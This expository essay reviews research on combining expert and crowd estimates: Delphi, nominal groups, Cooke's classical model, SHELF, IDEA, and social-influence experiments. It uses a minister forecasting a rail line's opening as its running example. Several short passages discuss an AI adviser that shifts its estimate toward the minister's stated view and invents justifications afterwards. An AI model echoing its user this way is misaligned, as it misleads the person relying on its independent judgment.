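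Boje and Murnighan found worse results for the nominal technique. They gave 324 students four problems, such as estimating the diameter of Jupiter and the number of dollar bills in a pound, and had them answer each problem three times. Between answers, nominal groups talked, Delphi groups exchanged written estimates and reasons, and other students reflected alone. The nominal groups were significantly less accurate than both the Delphi groups and the averaged answers of students who worked alone. Members of the nominal and Delphi groups tried to persuade the others by claiming relevant expertise, such as having taken an astronomy course or handled money in a bank.

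Boje and Murnighan suspected groupthink because the nominal and Delphi groups became more confident as their estimates got worse. But the students who worked alone also became more confident with each attempt, so rising confidence alone isn't evidence of group pressure. Since the students in the nominal groups had all written an estimate before talking, the experiment casts doubt on the value of talking, not of writing first.

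### Most of the gain comes from averaging

Graefe and Armstrong (2010) made the broadest comparison in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, eleven for each method, and asked them ten factual questions whose answers were percentages, such as what share of Americans were 65 or older in 2000. In the prediction markets, students traded contracts that paid according to the correct answer, and the final price was the group's estimate.

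| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Improvement on the average of the group's first estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 0.54 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 | 0.41 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | 0.17 (six groups) |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 | No first estimates |

The differences in error between the four methods were not statistically significant. Among the improvements in the last column, only Delphi's was.

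A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that averaging accounts for nearly all of the nominal groups' gain in accuracy. A typical member's silent estimate missed by about 9 points. Averaging the silent estimates within each group would have reduced the error to about 6.3, and after discussion and second estimates it was 5.9. Even that last 0.4-point improvement may not be due to the discussion, because Graefe and Armstrong took the mean of the first estimates but the median of the final ones.

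The overall effect was small, but the effects on particular questions were sometimes large. The nominal groups' final answers were 8.8 points closer to the truth than the average of their first estimates on a question about motor vehicle production, but 5 points further away on one about households with a computer. If the minister consults a group about a single opening date, she can't count on such gains and losses cancelling out.

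Seaver's own experiment adds evidence on how much people should know about one another's answers. Ten groups of four acquaintances, mostly graduate students, gave probabilities for two-option general-knowledge questions. Every group used each of the formats below, on different questions, and members always began by answering silently on their own. Seaver scored the probabilities with a rule that gives 0.5 to someone who always assigns 50% to each option and 1 to someone who is always certain and right.

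| Format | What members received besides one another's estimates | Score of the averaged final answers | Reduction in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Written reasons, without names | 0.573 | 25% |
| Mixed | Names and spoken reasons | 0.565 | 26% |
| Nominal group | Names and open discussion | 0.599 | 27% |
| Consensus | Open discussion and an instruction to agree | 0.572 | 53% |

Before any exchange, individuals scored 0.494 on average, slightly worse than coin-tossing, but the simple average of each group's four answers scored 0.562. None of the formats raised that score significantly, and they did not differ significantly from one another.

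Comparing the Delphi and mixed formats comes close to the missing experiment on anonymity. Both let people see the other estimates and some reasons, but only the mixed format showed names, and the scores were almost the same. The test isn't clean, because the mixed groups spoke their reasons aloud and the Delphi groups revised their answers twice. Still, seeing names apparently didn't help these students much, even though they knew one another.

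Talking did make the groups more overconfident. In a second session, the students gave probability distributions for questions whose answers were percentages. If the groups had been well calibrated, the correct answer would have fallen in the outermost 2% of their combined distributions about 2% of the time. It fell there 15% of the time before they interacted and 22% afterwards. The students' views had converged, and the combined distributions had narrowed more than their knowledge justified.

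Some evidence favors discussion. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment at a TEDx event in which the average of four discussion groups' agreed answers beat the average answer of 5,180 individuals. When the researchers asked group members what they had done, the most common answer was that they had shared arguments and reasoned together. This suggests that discussion can help a good deal when people exchange reasons, so the poor results above show that it is unreliable but not that it is generally useless. A group that keeps the estimates its members made before talking can at least check whether the discussion changed the answer.

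### Facts that only one person knows

Graefe and Armstrong deliberately chose questions that no student was likely to have special knowledge about. They expected structured methods to help more when members know different things, as experts usually do. In such groups, ordinary discussion can go wrong even if nobody is domineering or afraid.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best on the full set of facts. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose him. In other groups, Stasser and Titus divided the facts so that each member saw only some of his strengths and most initially preferred someone else. Together, the members still had enough information to identify the best candidate,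 but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose him.

The arithmetic of a conversation explains part of the failure. Suppose all five engineers know the same three reasons to expect the line to open on time, and each also knows one reason for delay that the others don't. Each of them sees three reasons against one and expects an on-time opening, although together they know five reasons for delay. If each engineer has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, the chance that somebody mentions a given fact known to *n* of them is

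1 − 0.7ⁿ

A fact that all five know has an 83% chance of being mentioned, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. On average, 2.5 of the three reasons for punctuality will come up, but only 1.5 of the five reasons for delay. The engineers will probably leave more confident of the wrong answer, having heard their colleagues confirm it. People also tend to argue for what they already believe, which makes the unshared facts even less likely to come up.

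Silent writing followed by a round of reading aloud should help, because the engineer who knows about the signalling fault has to list it before she learns that nobody else is worried. This is an inference from how the technique works, since Stasser and Titus studied ordinary discussion. The benefit also depends on what the leader asks. If he asks only for an opening date, the engineers can all write "1 December" and leave out what they know privately. If he asks what could delay the line, each engineer has a reason to write down facts the others don't know.

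### Reasons first, verdict second

In the nominal group technique, members list their considerations on a board before anyone votes. The minister could likewise ask a single adviser to list her considerations before she gives an estimate. Suppose an engineer writes that the signalling system still lacks its safety certificate, then estimates a delay of nine months. After the meeting, she says six. If she has crossed out the missing certificate because a colleague showed her that it arrived last week, the minister can check that. If she has changed her estimate but not her list, the minister should ask whether she was swayed only by the mood of the meeting.

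The minister could make the same comparison with an AI by having it list its considerations and give a probability before she reveals her view. If its estimate then moves towards hers, she can look for a new fact or corrected mistake that would justify the change. She can at least check a specific written reason, though it doesn't prove what caused the change. A person can give way first and find a justification afterwards, and an AI can generate one just as easily.

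None of these experiments tested whether listing considerations first improves an estimate. Boje and Murnighan asked for a fact or reason with each estimate, but their nominal groups still did worse than people working alone. So the minister can expect a written list to help her judge the adviser's change of mind, but she can't assume it will make the final answer more accurate.

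## How does structured expert judgment decide whose estimate deserves weight?

The Delphi method and the nominal group technique usually weight every member's estimate equally, by taking a mean or a median. In structured expert judgment, choosing the weights is part of the task. Reputation is a poor basis for choosing them. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) note in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that organisers often pick experts by experience, self-rating or peer recommendation, which in many fields are unrelated to how well people judge uncertain questions. The best-known alternative is to test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. These weights have usually outperformed equal weights, though mainly by producing narrower ranges, and their quality depends on the quality of the test questions.

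### Three uses for a first estimate

Suppose the minister's five engineers each privately estimate how many months late the rail line will open. Three protocols for structured expert judgment would handle those estimates differently.

In the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology, experts do not revise their first estimates. Each engineer states probabilities for the real question and for a set of seed questions, whose answers are unknown to the engineer but which the organisers know or will soon learn. The analyst then combines the engineers' answers, giving more weight to those who did better on the seed questions. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, describe the aim as "rational consensus", meaning that the group agrees on the method before anyone knows the result, and nobody has to adopt the result as a personal belief.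 The published reports name the experts but do not reveal who gave which answer. The analyst does know, and scores each expert, which addresses much of Sackman's complaint about accountability.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) also starts with private judgments, but the group then sees and discusses them. The facilitator asks the members to agree on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, which may differ from what any of them believes. An engineer who still expects a delay of 20 months could accept a distribution centred on eight months, as long as it left a fair chance of 20. The group settles how much weight each estimate gets in conversation, without writing any weights down. The members can discount an estimate based on an outdated report, but they can also give way to a forceful colleague, and an outsider would struggle to tell which had happened.

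IDEA stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". The engineers look into the question, give private estimates, see one another's answers and discuss them. Each then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst usually averages these. This is close to the estimate-talk-estimate procedure, but each step has more structure. For example, members state a lower and an upper bound before their best estimate, so that the best estimate doesn't anchor the bounds. As Hanea, Burgman and colleagues explain in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, the group is no longer fully anonymous once it holds a discussion, but the second estimates are still anonymous, so members can change their minds or refuse to without pressure. IDEA doesn't prescribe the weights, so an analyst can apply Cooke's to the second estimates.

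| Protocol | After the first estimates | Final answer | Who sets the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical model | No further estimates | Weighted average of the first estimates | A formula, from scores on seed questions |
| SHELF | Discussion | One distribution agreed by the group | The group, implicitly |
| IDEA | Feedback and discussion | Average of second private estimates | The analyst, usually equally |

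There is little evidence for choosing among the three protocols. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Healthcare Decision Making*, reviewed sixteen sets of guidelines, including those for all three, and found hardly any empirical support for most of the choices organisers must make. They recommend recording individual beliefs and not relying on consensus alone.

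### Scoring an engineer on twenty seeds

For each seed question in the classical model, an expert usually states three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% points. For example, an engineer asked how late a particular foreign line opened might say 2, 6 and 15 months. This means she thinks there is a 5% chance that the delay was 2 months or less, a 50% chance that it was 6 or less, and a 5% chance that it was more than 15.

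Her three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which she has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If those probabilities are right, then over 20 seeds about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers should fall in the four intervals. The calibration score measures how well the actual counts fit this pattern. Let *pᵢ* be the expected share of answers in interval *i*, *sᵢ* the observed share, and *N* the number of seeds. The analyst first calculates the relative entropy between the two sets of shares, which is zero when they match exactly:

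I(s | p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

If the engineer's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, 2N × I(s | p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Her calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. A higher score means the data fit her stated probabilities better. Cooke and Goossens use the score only to measure this fit, not as the probability that she is well calibrated.

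Suppose one engineer's counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1. The last two match the expected counts and contribute nothing, so the relative entropy is 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.45), or about 0.022. Multiplying by 2N, which is 40, gives a statistic of 0.89, with a p-value of 0.83. For a colleague with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, the relative entropy is 0.511, the statistic is 20.4 and the p-value is 0.00014. Ten of the 20 true answers fell outside this colleague's 90% ranges, when about two should have.

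| Answers in the four intervals | Problem | 2N × I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8, 9, 1 | Almost none | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | Ranges too wide | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| 1, 4, 14, 1 | Medians too low | 5.9 | 0.12 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | Ranges too narrow | 20.4 | 0.00014 |

With 20 seeds, an engineer's score falls much less if she is too cautious than if she is too sure. The engineer in the third row has ranges of about the right width, but the true delay exceeded her median 15 times out of 20. Such optimism could easily mislead the minister, but her score of 0.12 is only a mild warning.

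The score also ignores distance, so missing by one month counts the same as missing by ten. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, defend this because a study's questions often use different units, and nobody can sensibly add an error in bacterial counts to one in nitrogen concentration. The argument is weaker for the minister, whose seed questions could all be measured in months.

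### From scores to weights

An engineer could earn a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they told the minister almost nothing. The second score, information, therefore rewards concentrated answers. The analyst compares each answer with a background distribution, often one that spreads probability evenly over a range covering everyone's answers plus a margin. Let *rᵢ* be the share of that range that lies in the expert's interval *i*. With an even background, the information in one answer is

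Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

and the expert's information score is the average over the seeds. If the range runs from 0 to 40 months, an engineer who answers 4, 8 and 12 scores 1.19, and one who answers 2, 10 and 30 scores 0.24. The true answer plays no part in this calculation, so anyone can score well by giving narrow ranges.

An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Suppose the engineer with the narrow ranges had counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, the engineer with the wide ranges had 2, 8, 9 and 1, and these information scores are their averages. The narrow engineer's information score is five times higher, but her calibration score is about 6,000 times lower, so before any cutoff the wide engineer gets about 1,200 times as much weight. Cooke designed the formula so that calibration would dominate and experts could not make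 up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

The analyst sets the cutoff where the resulting combination scores best on the seed questions, which can exclude most of the panel. In 15 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, a single expert received all the weight, so the method did not average errors across experts.

Cooke proved that, in the long run, experts maximise their expected weight by stating what they believe. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, questioned whether they also have an incentive to be honest on each question. The proof concerns averages over many questions, so it doesn't answer Clemen's question.

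The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Averaging their 5%, 50% and 95% points instead can go badly wrong. If one engineer is nearly certain of a delay of 2 to 4 months and another of 20 to 22, averaging the end points gives 11 to 13 months, which both think almost impossible. Averaging the probabilities keeps both possibilities. Colson and Cooke report that averaging the points gave combined estimates with calibration scores below 0.05 in 18 of 33 studies.

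### Do the weights work on new questions?

Performance weights have done very well on the seeds, but the test favors them unfairly because the analysts used the same seeds to choose the weights. In 27 of Cooke and Goossens's 45 studies, the weighted combination had a higher combined score (calibration multiplied by information) than both the equal-weight combination and the best single expert. In another 15 it was identical to the best expert, and equal weights came first in only one.

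Clemen therefore tested the method on questions that had not been used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he examined, and a result at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in five.

Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that this test is biased against performance weights. Removing a seed takes credit away from the experts who did well on it, so those who did badly gain influence over the prediction for that seed. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert says it lands heads 80% of the time, another says 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If the weights are proportional to how probable each expert made the results, each expert gets a weight of one half,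 and the combination gives tails a 50% chance. If one tail is removed, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combination gives the missing tail a probability of 32%. Removing a head likewise lowers the probability of heads to 32%, so the combination looks poor on all ten tosses.

The bias is real, but it doesn't show that the weights work. To test them, Cooke took 13 studies with at least 16 seeds each, set the weights on half of the seeds and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons, and he put the probability of that happening by chance at 0.0012. That is too low, because the probability of getting at least 20 heads in 26 tosses of a fair coin is about 0.005. The two comparisons from each study also share experts, so they aren't fully independent. The result still favours performance weights,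 but less strongly than he claimed.

Colson and Cooke ran a larger test on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. For each study, they set the weights using 80% of the seeds and tested them on the remaining 20%, averaging the results over every possible split. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Adding 40 earlier studies, scored with a slightly different index, brought the total to 54 of 73 studies.

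On the new questions, the performance-weighted combinations had higher combined scores than the equal-weight ones because their ranges were narrower. They were about twice as informative, but their calibration scores were about a quarter lower. If the minister has to choose between two opening dates a few months apart, a narrower range may well be worth a small loss of calibration. If she mainly wants to avoid a delay outside the range she gave parliament, equal weights may be safer.

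Performance weights also seem to do better on central estimates. Colson and Cooke cite work by Eggstaff and colleagues on the earlier studies, in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions came from repeatedly dividing the seeds of 62 studies, so they provide far less evidence than 75 million independent predictions would.

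The benefit varied greatly between studies. At the 80% split, the weighted combination's score was more than seven times the equal-weight score in one study and less than half of it in another. The strongest predictor Colson and Cooke found was how well calibrated the best expert was, which makes sense because weighting can't help much if no expert on the panel is well calibrated. Neither the number of experts nor whether they were interviewed together or one by one made a clear difference, but with only 33 studies, Colson and Cooke could easily have missed a modest effect.

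Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the most favourable of these tests, so results from other teams matter. Eggstaff and colleagues also found in favour of performance weights. Lin and Cheng removed seeds one at a time, as Clemen had, and found a significant advantage across 28 studies but no significant one when they extended the analysis to 40. Overall, the evidence supports testing experts, but not assuming that the weighted answer will be better in any particular case.

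### Does IDEA's second estimate improve on the first?

In the classical model, experts never revise their answers after hearing from each other, so their estimates can't benefit from a colleague's correction. Hanea and colleagues studied the effect of such revisions in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Over four years, 150 people used IDEA to forecast political, economic and military events, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a given date. They worked online in groups of about ten and gave private probabilities before and after discussion.

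Most participants' forecasts became more accurate after the discussion, and their ranges narrowed. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without talking, so thinking again may explain some of the improvement. Participants who posted more comments and shared more material were also more accurate, but more careful people may both contribute more and forecast better.

Hanea and colleagues also checked whether discussion had made group members' answers less independent. They report that the correlation between those answers, accounting for the outcome, was effectively the same before and after. This is encouraging for anyone who wants experts to exchange reasons. But the participants could all read the same news before making their first estimates, so their errors may already have been strongly correlated.

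The tournament offers weaker support for performance weights. From the third year, the organisers put the previous year's best forecasters in a separate group without telling them. That group did best each year, and Cooke's weights slightly improved its forecasts in the one year with enough data to calculate them. Neither advantage was statistically significant.

Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA on quantities instead of yes-or-no events. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and asked them to estimate 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, including water temperatures and the density of crown-of-thorns starfish. Both individual and group judgments improved in the second round, and a group's average almost always did better than its individual members. Hemming and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the discussion, which cleared up ambiguous wording. If one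 engineer takes "open" to mean the first test train and another takes it to mean the first paying passenger, they are estimating different things, and averaging their first estimates won't help.

### A blind answer can still be a bad one

Experts in the classical model don't see one another's answers before giving their own. Even so, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. Keeping experts apart doesn't give them knowledge they lack or stop them from being overconfident.

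The minister's original calculation assumed that the AI was right 80% of the time when it worked from the evidence. If she instead consulted an adviser who never echoed her but was right only 55% of the time, agreement would raise her confidence from 60% to 65%, and disagreement would lower it to 55%. Even after a disagreement, she would still be more likely right than wrong, so she would never have reason to change her plan and would remain right 60% of the time. An adviser who echoed her in half of all cases but was right in 80% of the rest would raise that to 70%. A more accurate adviser who has heard her opinion can therefore be more useful than a less accurate one who hasn't.

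How sure advisers sound doesn't show which one is good. Hanea and colleagues found little evidence that confidence went with accuracy among tournament participants who had answered at least 20 questions. Cooke and Goossens describe an extreme case from a study of Dutch office rents, in which a risk analyst gave the most informative answers of the five experts but had the lowest calibration score, about 0.00006.

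### Choosing seeds that resemble the real question

A seed score is useful only if people who do well on the seeds also do well on the real question. Cooke and Goossens cite evidence that performance on almanac questions doesn't predict performance in an expert's own field. An engineer who knows the lengths of the world's railway tunnels may have no idea how long safety certification takes. Good seed questions for the minister would be how late comparable lines opened, or how long similar signalling systems took to pass their tests. The engineers must not already know the answers, which rules out projects they worked on. An AI adviser would need seeds whose answers weren't in its training data.

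The seeds in the office-rent study were of roughly the right kind. The experts' real task was to forecast rents for the buildings that an investment firm managed, and the seeds were published quarterly rent indices for large Dutch cities. Both depended on the same market, and the indices came out soon enough to check the experts' estimates against them.

But seeds this closely related create another problem, because the calibration score treats each one as a separate test even though rents in Amsterdam and Rotterdam often rise and fall together. A single misjudgment of the market could make an expert miss many of the 16 seeds, and a lucky guess about its direction could make an expert look well calibrated. The minister would have the same problem if a single shortage of signalling equipment had delayed all the lines that supplied her 20 seeds. She would do better to choose lines from different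 years and contractors, as long as the work was similar to her own project.

Doing well on good seed questions doesn't prove that an expert will be right about the question that matters. Analysts usually turn to experts because nobody can observe the answer in time, so most tests of the classical model compare experts' performance on some seed questions with their performance on others. A railway's opening date is easier to check because it eventually becomes known. If the minister's office keeps each engineer's first estimate until the line opens, it can add the result to that engineer's record and use it as a seed question for the next line.

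## Does seeing other people's estimates make a crowd less accurate?

Seeing other people's estimates reliably makes a crowd's answers more alike, but it can make the combined answer more or less accurate. Accuracy tends to improve when people write down their own answers first and then see those of several others with equal influence. It tends to fall when people answer in turn without first making their own estimates, or when everyone listens to one person who happens to be wrong.

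### Twelve students in separate cubicles

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) issued a much-cited warning in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They tested 144 students at ETH Zurich in twelve sessions of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006, five times each in a row. For two questions they learned nothing about one another's answers, for two they saw the average of all twelve estimates after each round, and for two they saw every estimate from every earlier round. The researchers randomly varied which questions went with which condition from session to session.

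An answer in any round earned 1.40 Swiss francs if it was within 10% of the truth, and smaller sums if it was within 20% or 40%. The students earned nothing for agreeing with the others or beating them, and they could not speak. They therefore had little reason to use the other estimates except to improve their own. They also rated their confidence after the first and fifth answers.

A crowd's measured accuracy depends on how researchers combine its estimates. Most of the students guessed low and a few guessed extremely high. Switzerland has 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the students' first estimates had an ordinary mean of 2,644 and a median of 130. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates and so limits the effect of very high guesses. The geometric mean for population density was 132. Across all the questions, the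 ordinary mean was closer to the truth than an individual first estimate only 21% of the time. On the logarithmic scale, the average was closer 77% of the time.

### More agreement, no more accuracy

When students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged, but the group's error, measured using the geometric mean, did not fall significantly. Their estimates also shifted, leaving the true answer further from the middle of their range and closer to the edge. Their confidence rose compared with that of students who had not seen others' answers.

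Suppose five engineers estimate the rail line's delay at 2, 5, 8, 12 and 18 months, and the line opens 11 months late. After each round, they see the panel's mean and each moves their estimate halfway towards it. In the table, diversity is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean.

| Round | Estimates, in months | Mean | Diversity | Average squared error of the individuals | Estimates above the truth |
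|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 8, 12, 18 | 9 | 31.2 | 35.2 | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | 5.5, 7, 8.5, 10.5, 13.5 | 9 | 7.8 | 11.8 | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | 7.3, 8, 8.8, 9.8, 11.3 | 9 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 1 of 5 |
| 4 | 8.1, 8.5, 8.9, 9.4, 10.1 | 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | None |

The mean is two months too low in every round, so the panel's average never improves. But if the minister sees only the last round, she sees five estimates between 8 and just over 10 months, and she could easily rule out the true delay of 11. The engineers might make the same mistake and feel surer of their answers. The drift was milder in the experiment, where an observer had to include about one more estimate at each end of the range to be sure of enclosing the truth than in groups that saw no one else's estimates.

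### The individuals did improve

The main reply to Lorenz and colleagues is that if diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, the individuals must have moved closer to the truth on average. By the diversity prediction theorem, the individuals' average squared error always equals the squared error of their mean plus their diversity. In the first round of the same table, the average squared error of 35.2 is the mean's squared error of 4 plus a diversity of 31.2. A typical engineer's error then falls from 5.9 months to 2.1, although the mean doesn't change.

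Becker's 2018 doctoral dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, reports that Farrell re-analysed the Zurich data in 2011 and found that individual error had fallen. Error also fell in a later online experiment, reported in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*. When people guessed a proportion on a scale from 0 to 100, the median individual error went from 11.9 to 10.0 and then 9.8 over three rounds.

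Whether influence did harm therefore depends partly on who uses the estimates. An engineer who has to act on her own figure benefits from seeing her colleagues' figures. The minister gains nothing, because she can average all five anyway, and she loses the wide spread that would have warned her how little the panel knew.

The claim that the group's answer failed to improve is also weaker than it sounds. Becker used a model calibrated on earlier data to argue that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a realistic improvement. The group's error did fall slightly, most clearly when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attributed this to their choice of feedback. The students saw the ordinary mean of their estimates, which was usually far too high, while the geometric mean was somewhat too low, so moving towards the feedback happened to bring them closer to the truth. Questions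 that people tend to overestimate might have produced the opposite result.

### Four neighbours or one centre

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a larger experiment that also varied who could see whom. They placed 1,040 people in networks of 40. Each person first estimated a quantity alone, such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Twice, they then saw the average answer of the people they were linked to and revised their own. In the decentralised networks, everyone had four neighbours. In the centralised ones, one randomly chosen person was linked to everyone else, and the others were linked only to that person. Participants saw the same screens in both and could not tell which kind of network they were in. Another 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

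In the decentralised networks, the spread of answers fell by 43%, but individual error also fell by 23%, the error of the group's median by 12% and that of its mean by 10%. The mean became more accurate in 12 of the 13 networks. Among people who revised alone, neither the mean nor the median changed significantly, so a second attempt does not explain the gain.

Seeing other people's estimates can improve a crowd's median and mean for different reasons. On counting questions most people guess too low, and a few high guesses pull the mean above the median. When everyone moves towards the mean, the median rises, usually towards the truth. The mean stays the same if everyone has the same number of neighbours and moves towards their estimates by the same proportion, as in the engineers' table. It improves only if the people whose estimates pull it towards the truth move less than the others.

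Becker and colleagues found that people with larger errors changed their answers more, even among people equally far from their neighbours' average (a correlation of 0.25). On questions where a network showed this pattern more strongly, its mean also improved more. Dalkey saw the same tendency in his holdouts and swingers, but Becker and colleagues could separate it from the fact that people far from the group have further to move.

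*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes improving a crowd's estimate by using people's resistance to influence. That should work where resistance reflects knowledge, but a facilitator who can't tell knowledge from stubbornness could easily make the estimate worse.

In the centralised networks, whether the group became more accurate depended on the central person's estimate. Becker and colleagues measured errors in standard deviations of the first estimates. When the central person's estimate was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, the mean's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32. When it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. Over all the trials, the group's answer did not reliably improve.

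The engineers' average can depend heavily on who is at the centre. If they all look only at the colleague who said 2 months and move halfway towards her estimate, the mean falls to 5.5 months, half the true delay of 11. If they look only at the colleague who said 12, it rises to 10.5 and is almost right. Putting an accurate person at the centre would help, but in this experiment people who were accurate on one question were hardly more likely to be accurate on another. Engineers answering questions from their own field may well be more consistent, which is the hope behind testing them on seed questions.

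### When the crowd starts far from the truth

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the accuracy of a crowd's average. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reply that the shape of the network is not enough to predict the result. They re-analysed four experiments, including those of Lorenz and Becker, with 2,885 participants in total, and found that the effect of social influence depended on how the first estimates were distributed.

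Their model gives one randomly chosen person an extra share ω of the influence:

group answer = ω × (that person's first estimate) + (1 − ω) × (mean of all first estimates)

Giving one person's estimate extra weight only adds noise if the first estimates lie evenly around the truth. But if a few absurdly high estimates pull the mean far too high, a person chosen at random probably didn't give one of them, and extra weight on that person's estimate can bring the mean down. In the Zurich question about population density, giving a third of the influence to a student who said 130 would lower the group's answer from 2,644 to 1,806, which is closer to the truth but still ten times too high.

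The data fitted this account. Almaatouq and colleagues checked whether each set of first estimates looked more like a symmetrical bell curve or a distribution with a long upper tail. Influence tended to increase the group's error for the bell-shaped sets and reduce it for the long-tailed ones. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had reported a related result from simulations, in which stronger influence generally helped groups whose average started far from the truth and harmed those that started close to it.

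There is a catch in the theoretical argument, because it counts how often the weighted answer comes closer to the truth and ignores by how much. If *n* people make independent estimates with variance σ², the variance of the group's answer in this model is

σ² × [1/n + ω² × (1 − 1/n)]

The variance rises with ω, while the expected answer stays the same. The extra weight therefore always increases the average squared error, because on rare occasions it goes to someone who is wildly wrong. With 50 people and an ω of one third, the variance is more than six times as large as with equal influence. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of measure matters. Their re-analysis also treats every exchange of estimates as centralisation, on the grounds that somebody always ends up with more influence than the rest, so it is better evidence about when influence helps than about which network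 is best.

An organiser who has kept the first estimates can deal with a long tail more simply by taking their median, which doesn't require participants to influence each other. For Switzerland's population density, the median is 130, much closer to the true value of 184 than 1,806 is.

### One minute of argument

In most of these experiments, participants exchanged only numbers. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, let people discuss their answers, and their results are the best evidence here in favour of discussion. This is the TEDx experiment that Stafford describes, with 5,180 participants. Audience members first answered eight general-knowledge questions alone, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

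On the discussed questions, the average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first estimates. The individuals' own error also fell by 31% after the discussion. Thinking again can't account for much of these gains, because on the four control questions, which nobody discussed, the second attempt reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%.

Discussion made the answers within each group converge, as they did in Zurich, but the groups moved apart from one another, so averaging across groups could still cancel many errors. The agreed answers were also less biased than the averages of the same people's first estimates. Navajas and colleagues compared the agreed answers with seven mechanical rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, and the groups did better than all seven. This fits what 100 students in a repeat of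 the experiment reported about sharing arguments, although people may like to remember their conversations that way.

In this experiment, one group's agreed answer was not significantly better than the average of its own five first estimates. The advantage appeared only with three or more groups. Several separate meetings, each held after private estimates, would therefore be closer to what worked than the minister holding a single meeting of five engineers. Her question would also be harder than estimating the height of the Eiffel Tower, and the main comparison covers only the 280 groups with complete answers, out of more than 900 that may have formed.

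### Speaking in turn

In all of these experiments, people committed to an answer before they learned anyone else's. Frey and van de Rijt removed that step in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* (2021). Some participants chose between two answers in turn and could see earlier choices, while others chose independently. On a set of 25 questions, the independent participants produced more correct majorities in every session but one, which was a tie. In one session, the majority was right on 24 questions when people answered independently and on 17 when they answered in turn.

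*When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, a summary from the European University Institute, adds that individual votes became more accurate on average, even though majorities were wrong more often. A simple calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose each engineer, working alone, has a 70% chance of judging correctly whether the line will open on time. If five engineers answer independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. Now suppose they speak in turn, and each one follows the earlier speakers whenever one side leads by at least two. This is sensible for each engineer, because two colleagues' judgments outweigh her own.

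The fifth engineer is now right 82% of the time, compared with 70% alone, but the majority is also right only 82% of the time. The loss grows with the size of the panel. A majority of 100 independent engineers would almost never be wrong. If they answered in turn, every engineer after one answer took a two-vote lead would repeat that answer, benefiting from what the earlier ones knew but adding no information of her own. The majority would then be right only about 84% of the time.

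Real people don't follow others quite so closely. The EUI summary describes a second experiment in which 100 people answered the same question online, one after another. Later participants eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but if the first few people got a difficult question wrong, the majority was still wrong after all 100 answers.

Frey and van de Rijt argue that their results differ from those of earlier experiments because of the order in which people vote and see other people's votes. Seeing other people's votes helps those who have already voted independently, because everyone's own knowledge is recorded before anyone is influenced. Without that first vote, some of that knowledge never reaches the group.

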